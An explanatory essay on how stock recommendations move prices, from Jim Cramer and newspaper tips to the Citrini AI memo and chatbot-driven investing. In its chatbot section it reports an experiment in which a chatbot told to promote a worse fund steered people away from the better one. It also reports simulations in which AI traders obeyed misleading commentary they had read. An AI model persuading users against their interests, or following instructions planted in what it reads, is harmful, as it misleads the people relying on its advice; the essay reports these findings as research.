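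Engelberg and colleagues also had daily audience figures, which ranged from 73,000 to 304,000 viewers. When about 34,000 more households with incomes above $60,000 were watching, the overnight return was more than 0.8 percentage points higher. Extra viewers on low incomes, who are much less likely to own shares, made no detectable difference. This is hard to explain if the price was only responding to news about the company, since the number of wealthy viewers is not evidence of what a company is worth. It is also not obvious why exciting markets, which might attract both viewers and buyers, would lift Cramer's picks so much more than comparable shares.

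Two smaller findings fit the same account. The jump was larger when Cramer recommended few other shares that evening, which left his viewers' money less thinly spread. It was also larger for shares he discussed at length than for those in the "lightning round", where callers name a share and he gives a quick opinion.

To separate Cramer's influence from that of other news, the researchers searched for articles about each company from the day before the recommendation to the day after. When they found none, the average abnormal return was 3.8 percent overnight but fell to 1.1 percent after 50 trading days. When they found other news, the average rose from 2.0 percent after one day to 2.7 percent after 50. The first result looks like price pressure that mostly reversed, and the second looks like information that had a lasting effect on prices.

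One weakness of the news comparison is that companies in the news tend to be large. Once the researchers allowed for size, other news made no significant difference to the overnight jump, so the jump was bigger in the first group mainly because its companies were smaller. The remaining 1.1 percent could be information, unfinished reversal or noise.

Some traders were already betting on the reversal by short selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. On the day after a recommendation, short sales rose from 2.5 to 4.2 per thousand shares outstanding. Borrowing costs went up too, mainly for the shares whose prices had jumped most, which helps explain why short sellers did not bring prices down at once. A viewer who bought a portfolio of the recommended shares with no other news a day after the show, and held them for 50 trading days, would have lost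 1.1 percent a month after adjustment for the kinds of share it contained. Engelberg and his co-authors found little sign that Cramer could pick winners, although less than a year of recommendations is a short record to judge by.

These numbers come from a working paper, and the average jump shrank as the sample grew. Dakken's *Booyah! An Analysis of Mad Money Stock Recommendations* cites a 2010 version with 826 shares and an average overnight return of 2.4 percent, so 3.38 percent is probably a high estimate. The published 2012 article, also called *Market Madness?*, still concludes that prices jump overnight and reverse over the next few months, most strongly for small, hard-to-trade shares. The jump is largest when many high-income viewers are watching, and "sell" recommendations have only weak effects.

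A later study, Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari's *Does the Mad Money Show cause investors to go madly attentive?* (2021), traced more of the steps between the show and the price, using 48,335 recommendations and mentions from 2006 to 2020. When a company's boss appeared as a guest, people looked up its official filings 27 percent more often than usual and posted about it 169 percent more often on Stocktwits, a social network for investors. On Robinhood, a trading app popular with beginners, the number of users who held the share rose by 1.6 percent the next day and returned to its old level within ten days. The price rose by about half a percent, but no significant gain remained by day 20.

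Pure price pressure should bring a share's price back to where it started. "Buy" recommendations as a whole went further, from a significant initial gain to a significant loss by day 20, while "sell" recommendations did the opposite. Cramer may have been choosing shares that were already overpriced. Dakken cites research by Lim and Rosario, who found that the shares Cramer picked himself had risen by an average of 4.45 percent in the 20 days before he recommended them, or 3.24 percent after adjustment for company size. If they were overpriced, part of the later fall might have happened without him, making the reversal larger than the price change his viewers caused. Overpricing would not explain why prices jumped during the broadcast.

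### Newspaper columns and old news

Share prices rose and fell in the same way after printed recommendations long before *Mad Money*. The *Wall Street Journal*'s monthly "Dartboard" column published analysts' favourite shares alongside others chosen by throwing darts. Barber and Loeffler (1993), in *The "Dartboard" Column*, found that the analysts' picks gained an average of 4 percent more than expected in the two days after publication, while trading volume doubled. Earlier studies of analysts' recommendations had found gains only about half as large. Part of the rise reversed within 25 trading days, and Barber and Loeffler concluded that the rise reflected both naive buying and real information.

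In May 1998 the *New York Times* ran a favourable front-page article about EntreMed, a company developing cancer drugs, and its share price tripled. The journal *Nature* and other publications had reported everything in the article five months earlier, but most investors don't read *Nature*. Huberman and Regev documented the case in 2001, and Engelberg and colleagues retell it as evidence that a price depends partly on how many investors notice a piece of information.

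A single company proves little about shares in general, but this case is hard to classify as purely information or purely pressure. The facts were new to most readers of the *Times*, though not to the market. If the earlier price had been too low because too few people knew about the drugs, some of the rise might have been justified. The date of the article shows that publication moved the price, but not what the right price was.

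Recommendations at the other extreme seem to contain information with a lasting effect on prices. *Yes, Virginia, there are Superstar Money Managers* (2025) covers 3,472 shares that well-known fund managers recommended at the annual Roundtable of *Barron's*, an investment magazine, from 1968 to 2019. The shares beat their benchmark by an average of 4.1 percent over the 30 trading days after the meeting, and the gain did not reverse in the long run. *Barron's* readers presumably bought the shares, which probably pushed prices up somewhat, but much of the gain should have disappeared if this buying had been the main cause.

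This is about the same size as the gain from a "Dartboard" tip, so it's hard to infer the cause of a price rise from its size. The adviser's reputation doesn't help much either, since Cramer was a professional investor too. The Barron's picks differ from Cramer's mainly in what happened over the following months, which nobody can know on the day of the recommendation.

### A fictional crisis and a real sell-off

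In February 2026 investors appeared to react to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a piece of fiction by Alap Shah and Citrini Research, a small investment research firm. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Written as if in June 2028, the memo describes an economy in which AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers, who have stopped spending. Unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent from a peak in October 2026.

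Citrini published the memo on Sunday 22 February. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, or 1.7 percent, according to PBS's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026). TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* named the memo as the main reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Fortune (2026) quoted a *Financial Times* comment that blog posts now move shares, "or at least where people think that they do".

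There was plenty of other news. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's tariffs, and Trump had announced a new 10 percent tariff, which he raised to 15 percent on Saturday. Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, also mentions that the AI company Anthropic had put pressure on IBM and Microsoft by announcing new features for its programming tool, Claude Code. Shares of investment firms such as KKR and Blackstone had been falling since the previous week, when a rival, Blue Owl, was reported to be limiting withdrawals from a fund.

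The table shows some of the largest falls. *Stock Market Update* reported the figures for KKR and Blackstone during the day's trading, and the others are from Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026).

| Share | Fall on 23 February | Other news that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.4% | Anthropic's announcement |
| KKR | 8.2% | Blue Owl's limits on withdrawals |
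| American Express | 7.3% | Tariffs, which affected the whole market |
| Blackstone | 7.1% | Blue Owl's limits on withdrawals |
| Salesforce | 5.1% | Existing fears about AI and software companies |

IBM's fall was the most dramatic, but it is poor evidence about the memo because Anthropic's announcement explains it at least as well. American Express's fall is better evidence, because tariffs, which are taxes on imported goods, should hurt retailers more directly than a payments company. Yet TheStreet Pro reported that retailers, drug makers and Apple held up while software, payment and delivery companies fell heavily. Sosnick (2026), writing for Interactive Brokers, listed Visa, Mastercard and the delivery company DoorDash among the businesses threatened in Citrini's scenario. So the memo is a better explanation than the tariffs for which shares fell.

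But the shares might have fallen even without the memo. For weeks, investors had been selling shares in companies that AI might harm. On 12 February, ten days before Citrini published the memo, the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent in one such sell-off (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). That was more than it fell on the 23rd. The same fears could have inspired the memo and lowered the prices. This is again the back-door path, in which news affects both the recommendation and the price.

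The timing is less helpful than it was for *Mad Money*. The memo had been available since Sunday, and prices had fallen in overnight trading, but Sosnick noted that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged on Monday and briefly rose before the selling began. A long essay takes longer to read and pass around than a shouted stock tip, so its effect could have been delayed by some hours. Something else could also have caused the selling in that time, and before 1 p.m. Sosnick wrote only that the memo was "said to be" behind the fall.

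An ordinary event study could underestimate the memo's effect here too. Subtracting the S&P 500's 1 percent fall from that of American Express leaves an abnormal return of about −6.3 percent. But if the memo drove down the whole market, this subtraction removes part of its effect. Comparing American Express with Visa and Mastercard would remove most of the effect, because the memo was bad news for them as well.

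The memo could have contained information even though it was fiction. It revealed no new facts about American Express, but an argument can change a reasonable investor's mind if the investor had not thought of it before. Others thought the argument was bad. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that week on a rebuttal from a large trading firm, which accused Citrini of ignoring basic macroeconomics. In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, Bloch began from the same premise about AI and reached the opposite conclusion. If the critics were right, the payment and delivery shares should have recovered relative to similar companies once the panic had passed.

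The market as a whole did recover. The Dow rose about 6 percent, from about 48,800 at the close on 23 February to 51,795 at the end of October, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026). This doesn't show that price pressure wore off, because eight months of other news also affected the index, and an index can recover while the companies named in the memo do not. The recovery is also consistent with Citrini's scenario, in which the market keeps climbing until October 2026 and the S&P 500 gets close to 8,000 before the crash. The real index was at 7,587 at the end of that month.

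The memo probably led some investors to sell payment and delivery shares that Monday, given which companies fell and how widely people were discussing it. It is much less clear how much the memo contributed to the fall in the whole market, because a larger AI sell-off had happened without it eleven days earlier.

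## When does a price move caused by a recommendation last?

A price move lasts if investors learned something true about the company from the recommendation, if nobody can profitably trade against the move, or if the new price changes what the company is worth. Tips that work through price pressure alone rarely have a lasting effect, which is why most of the overnight jump in shares recommended on *Mad Money* reversed within months.

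Suppose an analyst recommends a share that trades at $20 and is worth $20, meaning that the cash its owner can expect from the company justifies that price. Readers' orders can easily push the price to $23 the next day. For the price to stay there, investors must remain willing to hold every share at $23. For the share to be worth $23, the company must earn more than it would have without the recommendation. Someone who says that a share "will do well" might mean any of these three things, and a recommendation can cause the next-day rise without causing either of the other two.

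### What pulls the price back

Arbitrage, used loosely here, means trading against a wrong price until the price is corrected. A short seller who thinks the share is worth $20 stands to make $3 by betting against it at $23. If enough people do this, their selling pushes the price down. Existing shareholders can also push it down by selling their shares.

But short sellers have to pay to borrow the share. At a fee of 5 percent a year, waiting six months for the price to fall costs about 58 cents, which leaves most of the $3 profit. At 30 percent a year, the wait costs $3.45, so the short seller loses money even though the price falls as expected.

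The price can also rise further before it falls. If enthusiasts push the share to $40, the short seller is $17 down and may have to put up more cash or buy the share back at that price. A fund manager's clients may also see the loss and withdraw their money just when the bet has become most attractive.

Some evidence suggests that these obstacles matter. McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 stock-picking strategies after academic journals published them. The strategies stayed more profitable when they involved shares that were hard to trade or prone to large price swings unrelated to the wider market. Betting against a wrong price is most expensive and risky in those shares.

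A price can also stay up because the other shareholders hardly react to it. Suppose a recommendation creates new buyers who want 2 percent of a company's shares and intend to keep them. If the other holders sell 1 percent of the company's shares for each 1 percent rise in the price, the price has to go up by about 2 percent. If they sell only 0.2 percent, perhaps because many of them are index funds or founders, the price has to go up by about 10 percent. It can then stay there without any new information for as long as the new buyers keep their shares.

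Short sellers can lose money even when they are right about bad news, if the company's managers respond to the share price. Suppose a company worth $100 a share is planning an acquisition that would reduce its value to $90. A trader who realises this sells short at $97, and the price drops. The managers take the drop as a warning and cancel the deal, the shares return to $100, and the trader loses $3 a share. In *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang model this and conclude that investors may choose not to trade on bad news, so that it reaches prices more slowly than good news does. Their argument applies only to bad news that managers can act on, so it gives traders no reason to avoid shorting a share that is merely overpriced.

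### How a higher price can make a company worth more

When investors trade shares with each other, the company receives nothing, so a higher price adds nothing to its business until somebody acts on the price. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviews the ways this can happen. It quotes the investor George Soros, whose term "reflexivity" describes markets that affect the fundamentals they are supposed to reflect.

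The most direct way for recommendations to have a lasting effect on a share's value is for the company to sell new shares at the higher price. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, each worth $10, and recommendations push the price to $20. The company sells 10 million new shares at that price and keeps the $200 million in cash. It is now worth $1.2 billion and has 110 million shares, so each is worth $10.91. The recommendations have raised the value of each share by 9 percent, at the expense of the new shareholders, who paid $20 a share.

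Selling shares at $20 cannot by itself make them worth $20, because the value per share afterward is a weighted average of the old shares at $10 and the new ones at $20. To be worth $20 a share, the company would have to turn the $200 million it raised into assets worth $1.2 billion. If it wasted half the money, each share would be worth $10 again.

A high share price helps the company in other ways. It can buy a $100 million rival with 5 million of its own shares instead of 10 million, and attract staff with share options that look valuable. Bond and colleagues note that credit-rating agencies pay attention to share prices, so borrowing may become easier, and that customers and employees may treat the price as a sign of whether the company will last.

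The cinema chain AMC got real money out of a price rise of this kind in 2021. The pandemic had closed its cinemas, and its shares ended 2020 at about $2. Amateur investors then urged one another online to buy, and on 2 June 2021 the shares closed at $62.55. AMC reported these sales of new shares in its filings for that quarter:

| Sale | Shares | Average price | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open market, completed 13 May | 43 million | $9.94 | $428 million |
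| To the investment firm Mudrick Capital, 1 June | 8.5 million | $27.12 | $230.5 million |
| Open market, 3 June | 11.55 million | $50.85 | $587.4 million |

At the May price, AMC would have had to sell about 59 million shares to raise what it raised on 3 June. It warned buyers that day that the price reflected trading unrelated to its business and that they could lose most or all of their money.

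The buying did make AMC worth more, because the company raised $1.25 billion from the three share sales, but that was far too little to justify the price the enthusiasts paid. At the closing price on 2 June, AMC's market value was about $31 billion, roughly 25 times what the sales brought in. By the end of 2023, the shares had lost more than 90 percent of their peak value.

AMC is an extreme case, and it is harder to show that share prices affect ordinary companies. Companies with rising share prices invest more, but good prospects would raise both. Researchers therefore look for price changes unrelated to a company's prospects. For instance, when clients withdraw money from a mutual fund, its managers have to sell shares, even in companies they think will do well. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in a paper also called *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, used such sales to study takeovers.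 They found that a fall in valuation from the upper to the lower quartile made a takeover 7 percentage points more likely, against a usual probability of 6 percent.

Managers can also mistake price pressure for information. Goldstein (2019), in *Learning from Market Prices*, describes research by Dessaint and colleagues showing that companies cut their own investment after competitors' shares fell for reasons unrelated to the competitors' business. A badly founded "sell" recommendation might therefore harm a company it never mentioned.

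A fall in a company's share price can even reduce the company's value enough to justify the lower price. Normally a lower price attracts buyers. But in a model by Bond and colleagues, lenders use the share price to decide how much to lend the company. Heavy selling then cuts off its funding and makes it worth less, so selling is profitable when others are selling. This is much like Merton's bank run, except that the shareholders start it.

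The best evidence about analysts themselves comes from Derrien and Kecskés (2013), who studied companies that lost an analyst because a brokerage closed or merged with another. *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks* reports that these companies cut investment by 1.9 percent of total assets and new financing by 2.0 percent, compared with similar companies. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is $19 million less investment. The proposed explanation is that outsiders knew less about these companies and so charged them more for capital. This shows that analyst coverage affects investment and financing, but not that a "buy" makes a company more valuable than a "hold".

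However, in 1990 Morck, Shleifer and Vishny found that share returns added little to what cash flow and sales already explained about how much companies invest. They concluded that the stock market was something of a sideshow. Bond and colleagues reply that an average can hide a few important cases, such as a manager who cancels a disastrous deal after a bad market reaction. That seems right, but most analyst recommendations hardly move the share price, so they are unlikely to change a company's plans by moving it.

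### Forecasts that undo themselves

Recommending a trading strategy can stop it from working. Suppose a share will be worth $110 in a year and comparable shares return 5 percent. At today's price of $100, it will return 10 percent. Somebody publishes an article pointing this out, readers buy, and the price rises to about $104.76, at which the share will return only 5 percent. The forecast of a high return has made itself false by causing a price rise that lasts. People who already owned the share gain, while those who read the article late and buy at the new price earn only the usual 5 percent.

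McLean and Pontiff measured how much of this happens. For each of their 97 strategies, they imagined buying the fifth of shares that the strategy favoured and short selling the fifth it liked least. Then they compared returns in the years the original researchers had studied, in the gap before publication (56 months on average), and after publication. With $10,000 on each side, their estimates work out as follows:

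| Period | Average monthly profit | Fall from the original period |
|---|---|---|
| Years in the original study | $58.20 | – |
| After those years, before publication | $43.20 | 26% |
| After publication | $24.50 | 58% |

The 26 percent fall came before most investors could have read about the strategies, so McLean and Pontiff attribute it mainly to luck in the original data. If a researcher tries enough variables, some will appear to predict returns by chance. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published results. As evidence, they found that trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and that short sellers moved towards the shares with low predicted returns.

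The 32 points may overstate the effect of publication. Published strategies later keep about 53 percent of their original returns, while strategies that researchers find by mechanically searching through data, without an academic theory, keep about 51 percent. If the two kinds fade about equally, publication may not be the reason. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that the Sharpe ratio (a strategy's return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility) fell more after publication for strategies published later. The fall was 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. Faster trading on new research could explain that trend, but so could researchers testing more variables and publishing more flukes. The changes in trading make it likely that publication has some effect, though its size is uncertain.

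The legal scholar Saul Levmore argued in 2026 that a famous investor's predictions can also defeat themselves. He starts with the familiar case where Warren Buffett buys a share at $30 and the purchase pushes the price to $33. Other investors follow, and the prediction fulfils itself, at least for a while. Buying at $33 can still make sense, because Buffett presumably expected a gain of more than 10 percent.

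Suppose Buffett says that private equity funds, which buy companies not listed on a stock exchange, will bring poor returns. Investors withdraw money, and the funds can no longer afford every deal, so they drop the worst ones. If the five available deals would have returned 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 percent, the average return would have been 12 percent. With money for only the best three, the average is 16 percent. Buffett looks like a poor forecaster because his warning raised returns.

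The reasoning is sound if fund managers can tell good deals from bad ones before making them. It also depends on how large the withdrawals are and whether the funds raise the money elsewhere. Levmore admits that the effect would be hard to find in data because so much else affects private equity, and he expects it to fade as investors learn the pattern. A market guru's warning could therefore defeat itself, but there is no evidence so far that one has.

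### Trading before publishing

Someone who trades before publishing a recommendation needs the price to move only briefly. They know what the recommendation will say and when it will appear, so they can buy beforehand and sell to readers afterward. Their profit hardly depends on whether the company is a good investment.

An author whose recommendation is about to raise a share's price can earn a higher percentage return by buying call options than by buying the share. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share costs $143.64 and an option to buy it at $145 costs $2. If the share rises to $150.50, someone who bought the share gains about 5 percent, while the option is worth at least $5.50, a gain of at least 175 percent. The author needs only an option that expires within days, which is cheap because the price usually has little time to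 move.

American and European law both restrict profiting from the effect of one's own recommendation on a stock's price, mostly through disclosure. In the US, analysts at brokerage firms must disclose their financial interests in the companies they cover. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, also forbids firms from adjusting their holdings because of an unpublished report. Independent publishers are not FINRA members, so the main constraint on them is the general law against fraud. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is more specific and treats taking a position, giving an opinion in the media and profiting from the effect on the price as manipulation, unless the person properly discloses the conflict of interest at the same time. EU rules also require professional recommenders to disclose any position above 0.5 percent of a company's share capital.

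In June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left, a short seller who published as Citron Research, of fraud for trading around his own recommendations. *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, describes one episode. In November 2018 Left wrote to a portfolio manager, "Do you want to make some fast money", and proposed making a case that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen too far. Later that morning he bought Nvidia options, some of which expired in three days. He then tweeted that Citron was buying Nvidia and expected to see $165 before $120.

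Nvidia's shares were at about $143.64 when Left tweeted. Less than two hours later they were between $150 and $151, and he sold everything he had bought before the tweet, for a profit of at least $960,000. The shares closed at $154 that day and fell to $144 the next.

One stock's move on one day is weak evidence that a tweet affected its price. But the prosecutors' case against Left covered a series of trades from 2018 to 2023, with profits of at least $21 million. According to Law360's *USA v. Left*, a former Securities and Exchange Commission economist testified that Left's tweets had a statistically significant effect on prices.

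Left's Nvidia forecast came true when the shares reached $165 in March 2019 without first falling to $120. According to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*, his was the first successful criminal case against an activist short seller to focus on the trading rather than on false research. Some of the companies Left criticised turned out to be in trouble with regulators for fraud.

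Prosecutors objected to the impression Left gave of his plans. He told readers in a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. Edwin Dorsey, a newsletter publisher who attended most of the trial, summarised the prosecution's answer for Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*: Left knew he *would* trade, so he should not have written that he *may*. The judge told the jury that leaving out a plan to trade could make a statement a half-truth. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, thinks this stretches a rule meant for companies that sell shares to the public.

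Block has a point about where the rule came from, but the prosecutors' distinction is sensible for readers. Someone who reads "Citron buys" next to a target of $165 will assume the author expects to hold the shares for more than two hours.

The jury found Left guilty on 13 counts and acquitted him on four. The judge set sentencing for 31 August 2026, and Left planned to appeal. The most serious count carries a maximum of 25 years in prison.

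Other short sellers had already begun rewriting their disclaimers after the indictment in 2024. Muddy Waters used to say that it would start closing "a substantial majority" of its position once a report was out, and has since added "possibly all". In Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*, Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, predicts that the verdict will scare short sellers out of publishing. If it does, overpriced shares will take longer to fall. But short sellers willing to include the new disclaimer can still publish, and readers who know that the author is about to close the position may be slower to follow the recommendation.

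## What happens when many investors take advice from the same AI?

Investors who take advice from the same AI can make the same mistake at the same time, and their combined orders may then move prices. There is good evidence that chatbots change what people buy, and some evidence that the whole market behaves differently during ChatGPT outages. It is still unknown whether a chatbot raises a share's price by recommending it.

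### Why shared mistakes add up

Suppose 10,000 people each buy the wrong number of shares in a company, typically 10 too many or 10 too few. If their mistakes are unrelated, most cancel out, and the total is typically off by about 1,000 shares. If the mistakes have a correlation of only 0.1, the total is typically off by about 32,000.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the general formula for N traders whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

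variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as more traders join. The second stays the same however many there are.

Many investors who use the same chatbot can make the same mistake, as they can after a rumour or a television tip, but they don't need to hear from one another or watch the same programme. Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, expects them to apply sound methods carefully and still be "wrong together" because they all use the same tool.

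Using different chatbots may not help much. Ross and her co-authors gave seven language models 64 invented market situations and measured how far each model's trades departed from its usual response to a gap between price and value. These departures were so similar that averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of the variance. The departures were more alike among more capable models, though seven models are a small sample for that claim. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how similar they were.

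Correlated trading is helpful when the traders are right. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI traders who could see an estimate of the share's true value. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to that value. But when every AI trader read the same commentary claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high, adding AI traders made the price less accurate, and a market with only AI traders was less accurate than one with only random traders. The commentary also told the AI traders to use the lower value, so the experiment partly tests whether they follow instructions. A chatbot reading real news would usually find some disagreement.

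### What chatbots tell people to buy

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) cite a survey of 836 British retail investors (individuals who invest their own money). Of these, 54 percent had used AI to look up investment information, and 43 percent said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

For *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan asked several chatbots for stock recommendations every day. The resulting portfolios were undiversified and favoured large companies whose shares had been rising. ThinkAdvisor reports that a portfolio from one version of ChatGPT held roughly 20 investments, with 18 to 20 percent of the money in Nvidia, and that those from Claude, Gemini and Grok were similar. The companies in the portfolios appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company. The portfolios' returns did not differ significantly from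 those expected for the kinds of shares they held.

If 100,000 people each put $10,000 into such a portfolio, they would buy $180 million to $200 million of Nvidia shares. That is a tiny part of an ordinary day's trading in Nvidia, but it would be an enormous order for a small company's shares. Since the chatbots favour large companies, money invested on their advice probably moves prices less than the same amount invested on Jim Cramer's tips about small companies.

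The advice depends on what investors ask. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studies an American wealth-management platform with an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that when investors didn't name a share or fund, about 90 percent of the same assistant's "buy" recommendations were for funds. One fund, Vanguard's VTI, received 54 percent of the recommendations. VTI holds nearly the whole American stock market in proportion to company size, so heavy buying of it might raise the market overall but would hardly favour one company over another.

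The advice also depends on who asks. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 recommended different amounts of shares to men and women. Two-thirds of the difference came from differences in the prompts they wrote, and the rest appeared when the researchers changed only the gender label on identical prompts. So chatbot users don't all receive the same advice, but the formula above shows that even a weak correlation matters when there are many users.

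Chatbots may also pass on the recommendations of human analysts. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), language models that read analysts' reports mostly gave the same investment rating as the analyst, even after the researchers removed the rating from the text, and they agreed more often when the rating was left in. An investor who reads a broker's "buy" rating and then checks it with a chatbot might therefore get the same opinion twice and mistake it for confirmation.

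### Do people follow the advice?

Baldinger could see investors' conversations with the assistant as well as their trades. According to Gupta, investors acted within ten trading days on 36 percent of the answers that contained a "buy" recommendation. Some of these investors would have bought anyway. But after people started using the assistant, the share of their new purchases going into index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points, and it had not been rising before.

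In December 2025 the platform rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to encourage recommendations of specific shares and funds, then reversed the change in January, unintentionally creating something close to an experiment. Answers with an explicit "buy" recommendation rose from 18 percent to 33 percent, then fell to 6 percent. The proportion of purchases going into funds rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by 8. Many investors rearrange their portfolios around the turn of the year for tax reasons, which might account for part of this, but the rewritten instructions are the more obvious explanation.

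Chatbots can also persuade people to make a bad choice. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64 to 34 percent, and telling them that the bank stood to gain made no difference.

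The advice seems to have been good for most of Baldinger's investors. She estimates that using the assistant reduced the return they lost through poor diversification by an average of 0.43 percentage points a year. Correlated advice can make each investor better off even if it makes the whole market less stable.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

To find out how chatbots affect prices, researchers have looked at what happens when ChatGPT stops working. Company news confounds ordinary comparisons, as it does for analysts' recommendations:

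- news → chatbot use → orders → price
- news → price

An outage stops investors from using the chatbot whatever the news is that day, much as if a coin toss had decided whether they had access. OpenAI's incident reports list the causes of some outages, such as software bugs and database faults, and none of these causes has a plausible connection with the stock market.

He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 full outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. They lasted from 16 minutes to a whole trading day, with an average of about 100 minutes. For each of 2,340 shares popular with retail investors, He compared every five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. The main differences were:

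| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

Shares also moved together less during outages. Within an industry, the strongest common movement explained 14.1 percent of the variation in five-minute returns during outages, compared with 20.8 percent on ordinary days. Measures of disagreement between investors rose. He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors think alike, which turns their separate mistakes into a risk for the whole market.

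He also looked for signs of overreaction. On ordinary days, the price tended to fall further for about 15 minutes after heavy retail selling, then recover within three to five days. This suggests that sellers had overreacted and pushed the price down too far. The pattern weakened during outages, as one would expect if ChatGPT was contributing to it.

### Reasons for doubt

The fall in retail trading is believable. It remained when He left out days with company news and days with major economic announcements, and trading did not fall significantly on the day before each outage. The evidence that ChatGPT makes investors think alike is weaker.

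He didn't survey investors about their opinions, but inferred disagreement from unusually high trading volume, on the theory that people trade more when they disagree. One of the three measures compares a share's turnover with the market's, so it can also rise when people trade other shares less. A more direct sign of herding would be retail orders leaning more heavily towards buying or selling when ChatGPT is available. He found no significant change in this, only that the balance between buying and selling fluctuated less.

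A 5.6 percent fall in retail trading seems too small to explain a drop of more than a quarter in market-wide volatility. The sample also has only 21 outages, and market-wide volatility depends on whatever else is happening that day, so the 1.56 million observations are far from independent. One outage, on 20 March 2023, accounts for about 9 percent of the total outage time. The comparison period for that outage was the week of 13 March, just after Silicon Valley Bank had failed, when investors were panicking about banks. Volatility could easily have been lower on the 20th for that reason alone.

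The overreaction result is fragile too. Returns after retail selling differed between outages and ordinary days, but most of these differences are significant only at the 10% level, which chance alone would reach one time in ten. The results for buying point the other way. In figures He presented in June 2026, returns over the next three days were lower after heavy retail buying during outages than after heavy buying at other times, and this difference passes a much stricter test. It may be a fluke among many comparisons, but if it is real, people bought better with ChatGPT than without it.

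He acknowledges several gaps in the data. The data don't include prompts or answers, so nobody can tell what ChatGPT recommended. They also lack individual accounts, which makes it impossible to check whether the people who changed their trading used ChatGPT. Finally, they cover only one platform. If some investors switched to Claude or Gemini during an outage, the true effect of chatbots on trading is larger than the estimate.

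### The same outages, a different conclusion

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, studied ChatGPT outages before He did and reached a more favourable conclusion about ChatGPT. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, total trading volume fell by about 10 percent during eight outages between February and August 2023. The decline began only about half an hour after an outage started, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just released news, and larger among professional investors than among retail investors.

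That last finding is a problem for He's account, because an outage also affects professionals. If they trade less during an outage, that may explain some of the change in volatility.

In both studies, each trade moved prices less during outages. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading. Dealers lose money to traders who know more than they do, so they adjust their prices more sharply when they suspect an order comes from one. The explanation in He's study is that retail investors without ChatGPT go back to buying shares that have fallen and selling shares that have risen, which makes it easier for others to trade. Both explanations could be true.

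Cheng and his co-authors also report that trading with ChatGPT's help makes share prices more informative in the long run. This would be the best argument against worrying about correlated advice, but a two-hour outage by itself provides little evidence about the long run, so the finding needs stronger assumptions than the fall in volume does. Another study that He cites, by Even-Tov and colleagues, found that investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, which also goes against the idea that ChatGPT aligns people's investments.

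### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

In economics, herding usually means ignoring your own information because of what other people are doing. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a well-known herding experiment with four language models in place of 32 financial professionals. Each participant received a private clue about whether an asset was valuable, saw the earlier trades, and decided whether to buy or sell.

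The AI traders followed their own clue between 61 and 97 percent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Earlier trades led them to ignore it in at most 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for people, and even then they usually traded against the crowd. Ignoring other people's trades costs money, though, because those trades can contain useful information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the AI traders sometimes followed the crowd, but still not readily.

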